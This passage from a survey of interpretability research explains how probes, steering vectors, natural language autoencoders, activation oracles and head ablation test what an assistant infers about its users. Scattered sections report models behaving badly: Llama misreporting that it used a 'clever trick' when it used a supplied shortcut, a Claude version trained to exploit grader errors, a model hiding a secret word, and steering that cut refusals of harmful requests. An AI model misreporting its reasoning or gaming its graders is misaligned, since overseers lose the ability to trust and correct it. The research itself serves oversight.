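The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly $v$ changes the activations. To get $v$, a researcher could subtract the average activations for users who drink from the average for users who don't. They would then send the cocktail request without any remark about alcohol and add the scaled vector to the activations. If the cocktails become alcohol-free, and a random vector of the same length has no such effect, then the direction of $v$ can influence the choice of drink.

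This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, but it comes from activations the researcher has altered. The added vector may be much larger than any change the remark itself would cause. Even if adding it changes the answer, that doesn't prove that the same direction affected the answer in an ordinary conversation.

A failed push is also hard to interpret, because the best direction for detecting a property is usually not the best one for changing it. Suppose only two numbers in the activations matter. Drinkers and non-drinkers differ by 2 on average in the first number and by 1 in the second, but within each group the first has a variance of 16 and the second a variance of 1. If the two numbers vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by its variance, which gives weights of 0.125 and 1. The probe therefore gives the second number eight times the weight of the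 first. But turning a typical drinker's activations into a typical non-drinker's requires changing the first number twice as much as the second.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between these two extremes in three models. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the plain difference in averages than the best direction for probing was, in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. So if a researcher steers with a probe's weights and nothing happens, the model may still use the information.

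A probe's confidence in a case also may not predict the effect of steering on that case. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), which examines language models' failures on medical questions, found no correlation between the two (r = −0.002).

### A dashboard for the model's picture of the user

*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to do both for users. Its system, TalkTuner, used probes to read estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model of the time, and displayed them.

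They had language models role-play 13,900 conversations with users of known attributes, then trained two kinds of probe. For the *reading probes*, they added the unfinished sentence "I think the age of this user is" (or gender, or another attribute) after the conversation and recorded the activations at its last token. For the *control probes*, they used the activations at the last token of the user's message, where the model is about to answer a request.

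To test steering, they wrote 30 questions per attribute whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They pushed the activations towards opposite values, such as male and female, and GPT-4 tried to match each answer to the value used to produce it. Random matching would succeed about half the time.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
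| Reading probes, accuracy | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Reading probes, steering success | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Control probes, accuracy | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Control probes, steering success | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading and better at steering, which fits the later result from Sadeghi and Becker. Chen and colleagues suspect that the control probes steered better because their training data came from many different tasks users requested.

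Steering changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its representation of the user's socioeconomic status to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

The probes also did much better than asking the model. When the researchers asked it for the user's gender, it declined to guess in 88% of conversations. When they made it complete a sentence about the user's gender, it did better but sometimes still wrote "not specified", despite clear clues. They then used the *logit lens*, which shows the next word the model would produce if it stopped at an earlier layer. In the example they show, the middle layers gave the correct gender and the last two layers replaced it.

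Nineteen people tried the dashboard while asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the dashboard correctly identified their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, its accuracy was higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One participant asked for a ten-day itinerary for the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low on the dashboard, and received an eight-day itinerary.

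The same man had noticed that the dashboard showed him as female while the assistant was suggesting dresses. The probe had his gender wrong but correctly reflected how the model was treating him, which the researchers saw several times. Accuracy about the model's treatment of the user is what matters when judging whether an assistant used a preference.

The participants were mostly students and researchers, so the trial is better evidence about the design than about the public. A later trial of a similar display, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), had 246 participants, but that display showed traits of the model's behaviour, such as empathy and toxicity, rather than information about the user.

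### What a model infers from a hobby

Users who never state their gender may still give clues to it. In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) trained probes for gender, race and class on four open models. Their training prompts stated the user's attributes but also mentioned someone with different ones, as in "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich." This addresses the Rolls-Royce problem well, because a probe that reacted to "rich" wherever it appeared would do badly on these prompts.

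They then gave the models prompts that mentioned only a name, a job or a taste. For Qwen3 14B, the gender that the probes read from a user's job had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the actual share of women in that job. When users mentioned foods they liked, the probes on GPT-OSS 20B placed beer and hamburgers towards the male end and pastry and salad towards the female end.

A food preference could therefore change an answer in an unwanted way. Suppose a user says they love salad and later asks for career advice. If the remark changes the model's representation of the user's gender, and that changes the advice, a counterfactual test would detect the remark's effect. But this effect wouldn't show that the assistant had understood the user's preference for salad.

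The researchers looked for this kind of effect by putting a sport into the prompt as a stored memory and asking which of two jobs suited the user. GPT-5 recommended the stereotypically male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was male-associated, and less often when it was female-associated. But it refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman".

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti conclude that the representations actively shape such recommendations, but their experiments don't quite show this. They steered the open models only on questions that asked for a guess about the user, such as whether the user's name was Luna or Max. In the career experiment, they changed GPT-5's input and measured its output, but had no access to its activations. The model might associate boxing with certain jobs without representing the user's gender.

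Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, connected the activations to the recommendations more directly. They wrote pairs of conversations on the same topics, one with cues such as slang or a mention of Kwanzaa and one without. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. They measured how much the cues had changed the activations in the layers that carried the effect:

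$$s = \frac{\lVert h_{\text{cued}} - h_{\text{neutral}} \rVert}{\lVert h_{\text{request alone}} \rVert}$$

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. In the conditions where cues changed the films most reliably, the size of the change in the activations correlated with the size of the change in the recommendations, by up to 0.87 across the 50 pairs in a condition. The correlation was weak where the cues hardly changed the films.

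A strong cue might change the activations and the films separately, which would produce this correlation even if the activations didn't affect the films. So the researchers also removed the direction from the activations (ablation), and on some models this made the films less stereotyped. They acknowledge that the direction may represent the topic of the cues rather than a demographic trait. For example, the model may recommend films about Black culture because the user mentioned Kwanzaa, without representing the user as Black.

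### Revealed beliefs and the default user

An ordinary probe trained on users' true attributes learns to predict those attributes, but the model acts on whatever it has inferred about the user, right or wrong, as with the man who was offered dresses. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on what the model's own answers imply about the user. The paper comes from Transluce, a non-profit that develops tools for understanding AI systems.

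They call this implied attribute the *revealed belief*. To find it, they add a question whose answer depends on the attribute. If the model answers "Where can I renew my driver's license?" with an office in Tokyo, it has treated the user as living in Japan. They sample several answers, and a judge model picks the attribute value each answer implies, with "none of the above" as an option. Averaging the judge's probabilities gives a probability for each value.

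An answer that assumes an American user could be a response to the conversation or just the usual default. When they built their training data, Choi and colleagues therefore asked the same question with no information about the user and kept an example only if

$$p(a) > p_{\text{baseline}}(a) + 0.01$$

where $a$ is the attribute value that the prompt was meant to convey. It also had to be the most probable value. This is the same comparison as between a personalised answer and the baseline rate, but the margin is very thin. Suppose that 70% of default answers assume an American user. A prompt about a user from Ohio would pass if it raised this to 72%, and with only two sampled answers per prompt, chance could easily produce such a rise. The filter removes examples where the information clearly made no difference, but it doesn't guarantee that it made one in the rest.

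The next step is to use a method called LatentQA to train a *decoder*, a second copy of the model that answers questions about the first one's activations. The researchers give the decoder placeholder tokens and replace their activations with ones recorded from the first model. They then ask a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" and train the decoder to answer with the revealed belief. In the training data, a sentence describes the user and a separate question follows. The decoder receives only the activations from the question, so it has to rely on what the first model carried forward from the description. General-purpose tools that turn activations into text extend this idea beyond facts about users.

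The researchers set two criteria for a decoder:

- **Consistency.** Its answers should match the revealed beliefs.
- **Control.** If they change the activations until the decoder gives a different answer, the first model's behaviour should change to match.

They tested consistency on PRISM, a collection of real conversations between chatbots and people who also reported their demographics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched the user's true gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% for asking the model. It matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the true gender did. So the decoder is better at recovering how the model will treat users than at recovering their true gender.

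This result covers only gender in one fairly small model, because most questions that would reveal a belief also distort it. For instance, when asked to write a story about the user, the model almost always made the main character female. Only two requests worked well enough, one for a Wikipedia summary box about the user and one for an obituary. The researchers also kept only conversations where both requests revealed the same gender, which probably left out many uncertain cases.

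Two decoder designs read the model's picture of the user about equally well but performed differently in the control tests. One decoder received activations from a single middle layer and the other from every layer. The researchers adjusted the activations in small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from female to male. The model's behaviour mostly changed to match when they used the all-layer decoder, but changed much less when they used the single-layer decoder.

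The researchers also tried a change that didn't depend on the decoder. They found small sets of neurons that influenced the model's beliefs about a user's country, including 14 for France, and amplified them. The model became more likely to give France as the user's country, and both decoders' answers tracked this shift fairly closely, although neither had been trained on such changes. Transluce has published both decoders, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

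### A user in 128 numbers

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) look for one compact representation that can be used for both reading and steering. After a conversation, they first ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user, covering 13 attributes such as gender, income and intent. They record the probability the model gives each option, averaged over different wordings and orders.

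Then they give a second copy of the model the same questions without the conversation. The copy can learn about the user only from 128 numbers:

$$v = A h, \qquad h' = h_{\text{copy}} + B v$$

The matrix $A$ compresses the first model's activations $h$ into the short vector $v$, and $B$ writes $v$ into the activations of the copy. Training adjusts only $A$ and $B$, to make the copy's answers as close as possible to those of the first model, which saw the conversation. Anything the copy gets right about the user must have come through the 128 numbers in $v$.

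On Llama 3.1 8B, probes that read the short vector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.67. Probes on the full activations scored 0.70 and probes on random vectors 0.32, so the compression lost little. For steering, the researchers pushed the vector from one attribute value towards another and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answer changed:

| Model | Short vector | Full activations | Random vector |
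|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

These figures may overstate how well the method works, because its training rewarded changing exactly this kind of answer. Steering one attribute in Llama also changed the answers about the other attributes 37% of the time on average.

A separate test measured an ordinary behaviour, refusal. Llama refused 98% of harmful requests. When the researchers shifted the vector away from a user with bad intentions and towards one with good intentions, refusals fell to 62%. Shifting it towards a different gender, or in a random direction, reduced them to 87%. The user's apparent intent therefore influences refusal, though the unrelated shifts caused a drop more than a quarter as large.

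The average of all the short vectors gives another picture of the default user. In all three models, this user was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, although only the good intentions were decoded with high confidence. Choi and colleagues describe an American default, but the two results don't necessarily conflict, because Holmov and colleagues averaged over a particular set of conversations, while Choi and colleagues ran the model without information about the user. The default found without user information is the right one for comparing a fitting answer with a default answer.

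Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on explicit statements, such as "I don't have much money", placed before an unrelated task. In Llama, these probes had an F1 score of 0.99 on new prompts of the same kind, but only 0.43 when used to recover the model's beliefs from natural conversations. A score near 0.99 may show only that the probe detects a declaration, which would be a serious problem for studying stated preferences because they are declarations too.

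### From demographic traits to a stated preference

Most of this research is about traits that the model infers and the user may not want it to use, such as gender and age. One of Holmov and colleagues' 13 attributes is closer to a preference, the kind of evidence a user favours (anecdotal, intuitive, empirical or theoretical), but the model infers this too.

In *Steerable Chatbots* (2025), Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues steer open models along preferences such as budget or luxury restaurants. They derive their vectors from example answers that would suit each kind of user, so the vectors represent answers rather than users. Steering towards answers without alcohol, for example, shows only that the model can write such answers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) studies the model's own preferences, using probes that predict which of two tasks the model will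 choose.

Testing a stated preference would require different training data. If a user has said "I do not drink alcohol", the words already give the answer away, and the floor is close to the ceiling. Researchers could lower the floor with pairs of statements that contain the same words:

- "I am teetotal and my sister is a wine lover."
- "I am a wine lover and my sister is teetotal."

A program that only counts words would be right half the time, so a probe that did much better would have to use information about who prefers what. The probe should then be tested on natural conversations, indirect hints and changes of mind, since the result for explicit statements suggests that success on one format may not carry over to others.

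Where the activations are read also matters. At the remark itself, they will almost certainly hold the preference, because the model has just processed those words. A reading at the point where the model picks a drink, perhaps many messages later, is more informative. Following Yan and colleagues, a researcher could run the same conversation with and without the remark and compare the activations at that point.

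The researcher would then have to use steering to distinguish a representation of the user from a tendency to avoid certain words. They could add the "does not drink" vector to conversations without the remark and send the requests used earlier to test for understanding. If the vector represents the user's preference, adding it should remove the Marsala from the tiramisu but still allow a bottle of wine for the colleague who loves it. If adding it removes the wine as well, the vector probably just suppresses mentions of alcohol. A vector for another preference, such as short emails, would make a good control.

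Sparkling water at lunch remains a hard case because 90% of the default answers already contain no alcohol, so adding the vector can raise that share by at most ten points. The researcher could instead leave the remark in the input and shift the activations towards "this user drinks". If wine then appeared in about 10% of the answers, as it does by default, the representation had probably been keeping it out. But a strong enough shift might make the model suggest wine to anyone, so the researcher would have to keep the shift about as large as the change that the remark itself produces.

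## Turning activations into written explanations

A probe can find only the trait a researcher trained it to find. Suppose an assistant suggests sparkling water because it has taken the user for a child. A probe for drinking habits might output "does not drink", and the researcher may never think to train one for age. Some newer tools describe activations in words, so the researcher doesn't need to name a trait first.

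### From activations to text and back

The most ambitious of these tools is the *natural language autoencoder*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one for each of three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An autoencoder has one half that compresses data and another that restores it, and in this kind the compressed version is a passage of English.

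Both halves start as copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* receives the activations from one token at one layer, in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only that description and tries to produce the original numbers. Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction, which is the *reconstruction loss*:

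$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations, $z$ is the description the verbaliser writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the size of its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, as training makes it more likely to write descriptions that led to better reconstructions.

A copy of Claude that hasn't been trained for this task writes nonsense when given activations in place of a word. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and note what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both halves of the system on these notes, and they admit this step may have introduced unknown biases.

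They report quality as the *fraction of variance explained*:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the loss from guessing the average activations, $\bar{h}$, every time. That guess scores 0 and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The practice notes alone brought the score to about 0.3–0.4, and the main training raised it to 0.6–0.8. A score of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

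### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The loss rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, even if it is false or unreadable. In early runs without the practice notes, some verbalisers' text became garbled while their scores kept rising.

Readable text could also carry a private code between the two halves. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

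But many of the details are still wrong. For a couplet about a man and a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the input. For a passage about Korean historical records, another named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The false claims were typically on the right subject, as the chronicle was.

The researchers deleted claims from descriptions one at a time to see why such errors survive training. Deleting a true claim usually hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting one on the right theme hurt more than deleting an unrelated one. An invented detail can therefore help the reconstructor by pointing it towards the right subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

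The same could happen with a preference. If a user has said that they don't drink, "the user is a recovering alcoholic" might lead to nearly as good a reconstruction as an accurate description. Leaving the preference out can also have little effect on the score. If the user's abstinence accounts for 1% of the variance in the activations, a description that omits it loses only about 0.01.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, recommends reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings by other methods. Themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. However, the researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the input text, such as whether a user mentioned a jacket, because the text shows whether they are true. It can't confirm a description's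 claim that the model suspects something.

A theme's absence from a description is weak evidence too. In one safety test, Claude sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. The layer also matters. In another experiment, descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of a model included the motive behind the model's odd behaviour, while descriptions from one trained two thirds of the way through included only the behaviour. If a description of the word "sparkling" never mentions abstinence, the information may still be present at another token or layer.

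### A user mistaken for a Russian speaker

Early training versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the prompt was entirely in English and mentioned vodka, and the model replied in Russian.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions token by token and found references to Russian before the word "vodka". A token's activations can draw only on earlier text, so vodka, the obvious explanation, could not have caused those references. The model seemed to have inferred from slight and misleading cues that the user's first language was "really" Russian.

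In one of several checks, the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. So the word "vodka" wasn't necessary for a Russian reply, though it may have contributed to the original one, as in other cases of pre-emption.

Next, the researchers counted mentions of languages in the descriptions of five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. References to the reply's language appeared well before the reply began, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. An autoencoder that invented languages at random would not produce this pattern.

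The researchers then suspected that some training examples paired an English translation of a foreign-language prompt with an answer in the original language, which could teach a model to guess the user's "real" language and reply in it. They later found such examples. This is the most convincing check, because the examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate. Retraining the model without these examples would test the explanation more directly.

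The researchers may not have needed the autoencoder to think of this cause. *Would this change your answer?* reports a test in which two older Claude models read a description of the language switching and suggested five possible causes. Claude Opus 4.1 named the faulty training data first in nine of ten attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5 named it among its first three guesses in six of ten. The people who wrote the description already knew the cause, which may have made it easier to guess. Still, a list of guesses doesn't show which one is right, while the early references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to pursue one of them.

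Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also argue that an unprompted mention is better evidence than an answer to a question. If they had asked a tool whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, the tool might have guessed yes because the question suggested it.

A description shows what the model represented, but not whether the model used it. To test for use, a researcher can edit the description, have the reconstructor convert both versions into activations, and steer the model with the difference. In the carrot couplet, the model had planned to end with "rabbit". Changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time. A similar edit could change a description of someone who avoids alcohol to say they enjoy it.

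### Asking about activations, or splitting them into parts

*Activation oracles* answer a researcher's questions about activations. They extend LatentQA, the method used by the decoders that read a model's beliefs about users, to questions on any subject. Anthropic trained them to answer questions about a model's instructions and yes-or-no questions about texts, and to predict the words before or after a given token.

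In one test, another model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The researchers gave the oracle activations from just before that model answered and asked, "What is the secret word?" In three of four tests on models with hidden knowledge or faults, the oracles matched or beat the best earlier method, even though their training had used only activations from the original models, before anyone had taught those models a secret.

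An oracle may infer something that the model did not. In Anthropic's example, a model has noticed several things about a user but has not concluded that the user is Irish. An oracle reading the same activations might put the clues together and report "Irish". Similarly, if a user ordered tonic water and turned down the wine pairing, an oracle might read both facts from the activations and report that the user doesn't drink, even though the assistant was about to suggest a gin and tonic.

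*Sparse autoencoders* are less likely to add conclusions of their own because they are much simpler. They express the activations as a sum of a few *features*, chosen from a large set of directions learned in training. For the remark about alcohol, the active features might include one for drinks and one for refusals. A person or another model still has to label each feature by interpreting the texts in which it is most active. The fixed set of features also has gaps, and a general feature for refusals wouldn't show what the user had refused.

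*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi et al., 2025) combines the two approaches. An encoder turns each token's activations into 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768, and a decoder answers questions from those concepts alone. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so the question can't affect which concepts it selects. Researchers can also inspect the concepts behind any answer.

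The researchers trained the encoder and decoder on web text, which they cut into consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The decoder received the concepts from one piece and had to predict the next. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about 78 attributes that Llama 3.1 8B had assumed about its users, such as marital status. They held back gender and age for the test.

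The decoder did about as well on those two attributes as a LatentQA decoder that could read the full activations. It did much worse when the researchers replaced its encoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, so training the encoder and decoder together evidently helped.

The concepts are sometimes hard to interpret as evidence. For a user with "male-pattern genetic predispositions", the relevant concepts included the names *Jeff* and *Luis*. Those names suggest a man, but someone who saw only the labels might conclude that the model was representing two people.

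Huang and colleagues also tested whether the decoder could reveal when Llama used information from its prompt. They asked Llama for a very large prime number, such as the 9,950th, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to claim it had used a clever mathematical trick. The decoder revealed the hint far more often than Llama did, but it did best when they removed the 16-concept limit and let it read the full activations. That version lacks the short list of concepts that makes the decoder's answers easy to check.

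### Can these tools predict what an edit will do?

An accurate description may not explain the answer. CHIVE, the pipeline in *Would this change your answer?*, tests whether an explanation helps someone predict how a model will respond to an edited prompt.

In one example, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function *randomNum*. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of error in 26 of 30 answers. The inputs were misleadingly named *max* and *min*. When an automated investigator renamed them *a* and *b*, the error appeared in 1 of 30 answers.

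CHIVE finds and tests such cases in four steps:

1. The model under study answers each of thousands of prompts 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers, looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time, and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it.
3. An Opus agent tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model answers another 30 times, and a separate model counts how often the behaviour occurs.
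4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

The researchers then turned individual edits into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between made the labels less likely to be due to chance. The false claims were plausible because the agent had picked those edits to try.

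For Gemma, this left 1,294 claims after quality checks. A predictor model read the original conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs, it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The scores below give the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

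| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The tools didn't help with a second model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more consultations or more tokens per consultation made no difference.

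To find out why, the researchers examined the autoencoder's descriptions for 479 edits that had changed the behaviour. The descriptions often mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only three edits (0.6%). For the lunch request, a reader might see "the user avoids alcohol" and "sparkling water" with no indication of whether the two were connected.

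Weaker hints were more common. A judge model found at least one hint of a connection for 47% of the edits that worked and 30% of those that didn't. By Bayes' rule, such a hint raises an even chance that an edit worked to about 61%. But the conversation already gave the predictor most of this information, and adding the hints improved its score by only 0.001.

The descriptions could also make an answer that came from the input look like a default. In one case, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up "xqc", a famous streamer whose name it had copied from the settings of an unrelated tool in its input. When the researchers changed that setting, Gemma stopped choosing "xqc". But the descriptions at that point mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had drawn on general knowledge. A tester could make the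 same mistake about sparkling water if the descriptions mentioned only popular lunch drinks.

This result applies only to tools that read activations, not to methods that intervene inside the model. The researchers didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because it could then have run something close to the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how high a perfect read-only tool could score, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone tries the edit.

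The same kinds of tools have done better on models deliberately trained to have faults. In one of Anthropic's tests, a version of Claude had learned to exploit known errors in the system that graded it, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. Automated investigators using a natural language autoencoder found the underlying motive 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for those using other tools.

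*Would this change your answer?* suggests a reason for the difference. A trained fault often shows up as something in the activations that has no source in the prompt, such as the secret word in the hint-giving game. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually in the prompt, so finding it in the activations adds little.

This distinction also fits the Russian case, where the descriptions revealed an assumption that the user had never stated. Descriptions are less useful for testing a stated preference, because the tester already knows that the user doesn't drink. If a description repeats this at the word "sparkling", the information reached that point, but the model might still have chosen the same drink without it.

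### Training a model to predict its own answers

CHIVE also provided training data. The researchers showed models their own conversations, asked whether a particular edit would have changed the answer, and trained them on the measured results. Qwen3-8B received about 37,000 such questions.

One test used Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers added a sentence giving the user's own opinion, and the model agreed with that opinion. They then asked whether it would have answered differently without the added sentence. This is similar to asking an assistant whether it would have suggested sparkling water if the user had never mentioned alcohol.

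Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had made the difference and 9% of those where it hadn't. If the two kinds of case were equally likely, a yes from the trained model would raise the probability that the opinion had made the difference to about 90%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B still answered yes too rarely. It never did so wrongly, but it identified only 11% of the real effects.

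These gains don't seem to come from the model inspecting its own activations. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about each other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as that model predicted its own. A developer could therefore have a separate model make the predictions.

Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits, but their confident and often wrong predictions misled stronger models.

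### How Anthropic uses these tools

Anthropic uses the tools despite these weaknesses. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand every mechanism in a model towards safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that reasoning traces may be becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's trace is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The team also investigates what a model was "thinking" when it did something unwanted, and which parts of the context led to it.

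Lindsey says the concern about reasoning traces makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic has used natural language autoencoders to examine Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release. A tool that sometimes raises false alarms can still be useful in this kind of examination, because someone can investigate further. But a tester who wants to know why one user got sparkling water has to rely on the tool's description of that single case, unless they also run an experiment.

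The amount of text a natural language autoencoder generates also limits its use. It writes about 500 tokens for each token it examines, so explaining every token of a 200-token answer would take about 100,000 tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. An assistant's memory notes and past messages can easily exceed that, so a tester would have to choose which tokens to examine.

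## Switching off parts of the model

In CHIVE's tests, tools that only read activations did not help predict the effects of edits. *Ablation* is a more direct method, in which a researcher switches off one part of the model while it answers and measures what changes.

Researchers often start with attention heads. LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. Each head adds its output to a running total of the activations at a token, and later layers work from that total. To ablate a head, researchers replace its output with zeros, its average output over many texts, or its output from an unrelated text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) explains that averages are less likely than zeros to produce activations that never occur in normal use. It also describes an early test on the 144 heads of an older model, BERT, in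 which most heads made little difference when researchers removed them.

Suppose a user says they don't drink and asks for a cocktail, and the assistant suggests something alcohol-free. If a researcher removes one attention head and the assistant suggests a gin cocktail instead, the answer in this conversation depended on that head. But the head may not carry the preference. It might help the model process any sentence with "not" in it, or find what the user said earlier. If the answer stays alcohol-free, the head may still have contributed, because ablating a component is a counterfactual test and can miss causes just as deleting the user's remark can.

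### Preference Heads

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, used ablation to look for heads that bring a user's preferences into the answer. Their data came from LaMP, a benchmark in which each user has a profile of past writing or choices. Each request also has a reference text, such as the headline a particular journalist gave an article.

They first measure how well the model predicts the reference text $y$ from the request $x$ and the user's profile $u$. The *loss* is the average negative log-probability of its tokens:

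$$\mathcal{L}(M,x,u,y) = \frac{1}{T}\log\frac{1}{P_M(y \mid x,u)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens and $P_M(y \mid x,u)$ is the probability that the model $M$ gives the whole text, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The *Preference Contribution Score* of a head $h$ is the average rise in loss when they remove it:

$$\text{PCS}(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(M_{\setminus h},x,u,y) - \mathcal{L}(M,x,u,y)\right]$$

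For example, if the model gives every token of a headline a probability of 20%, the loss is 1.61. If switching off a head lowers that probability to 16%, the loss rises to 1.83, and the head's score is the increase, 0.22. The researchers compute this score for every head and call the top few *Preference Heads*.

They then use these heads to make answers more personal. At each token, the model runs once as normal and once without the Preference Heads, which gives two sets of raw scores for the possible next tokens. The software combines them:

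$$\tilde{\ell} = (1+\gamma)\,\ell_{\text{full}} - \gamma\,\ell_{\text{ablated}}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the adjustment, and at zero the model writes as usual. Suppose "water" and "wine" both have a raw score of 3 in the full model, but "water" falls to 2 without the Preference Heads while "wine" stays at 3. With $\gamma = 1$, "water" gets $2 \times 3 - 2 = 4$ and "wine" gets $2 \times 3 - 3 = 3$. If these were the only two options, the probability of "water" would rise from 50% to 73%.

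Because the top heads differed a lot between users, the researchers also grouped users with similar profiles and found a set of heads for each group. A new user gets the heads of the nearest group or a weighted mix of heads from several groups.

### Mixed results on three models

The researchers compared their method with three others that also amplify a difference between two predictions. One weakens the context, one compares layers, and one switches off heads that retrieve facts. The table gives the ROUGE-1 score, which measures how many words an output shares with the reference text, for their method and for the best of the three rivals:

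| Model | News headlines | Scholarly titles | Paraphrased tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.1787 vs 0.1768 | 0.3243 vs 0.4010 | 0.3389 vs 0.3368 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.1627 vs 0.1642 | 0.4071 vs 0.4311 | 0.3533 vs 0.3590 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1536 vs 0.1362 | 0.3983 vs 0.4375 | 0.3441 vs 0.3407 |

The method performed best in four of the nine comparisons, mostly by small margins, but ranked last of the four methods on scholarly titles with every model. Perhaps a paper's title depends more on its abstract than on its author's habits, so amplifying those habits makes the results worse.

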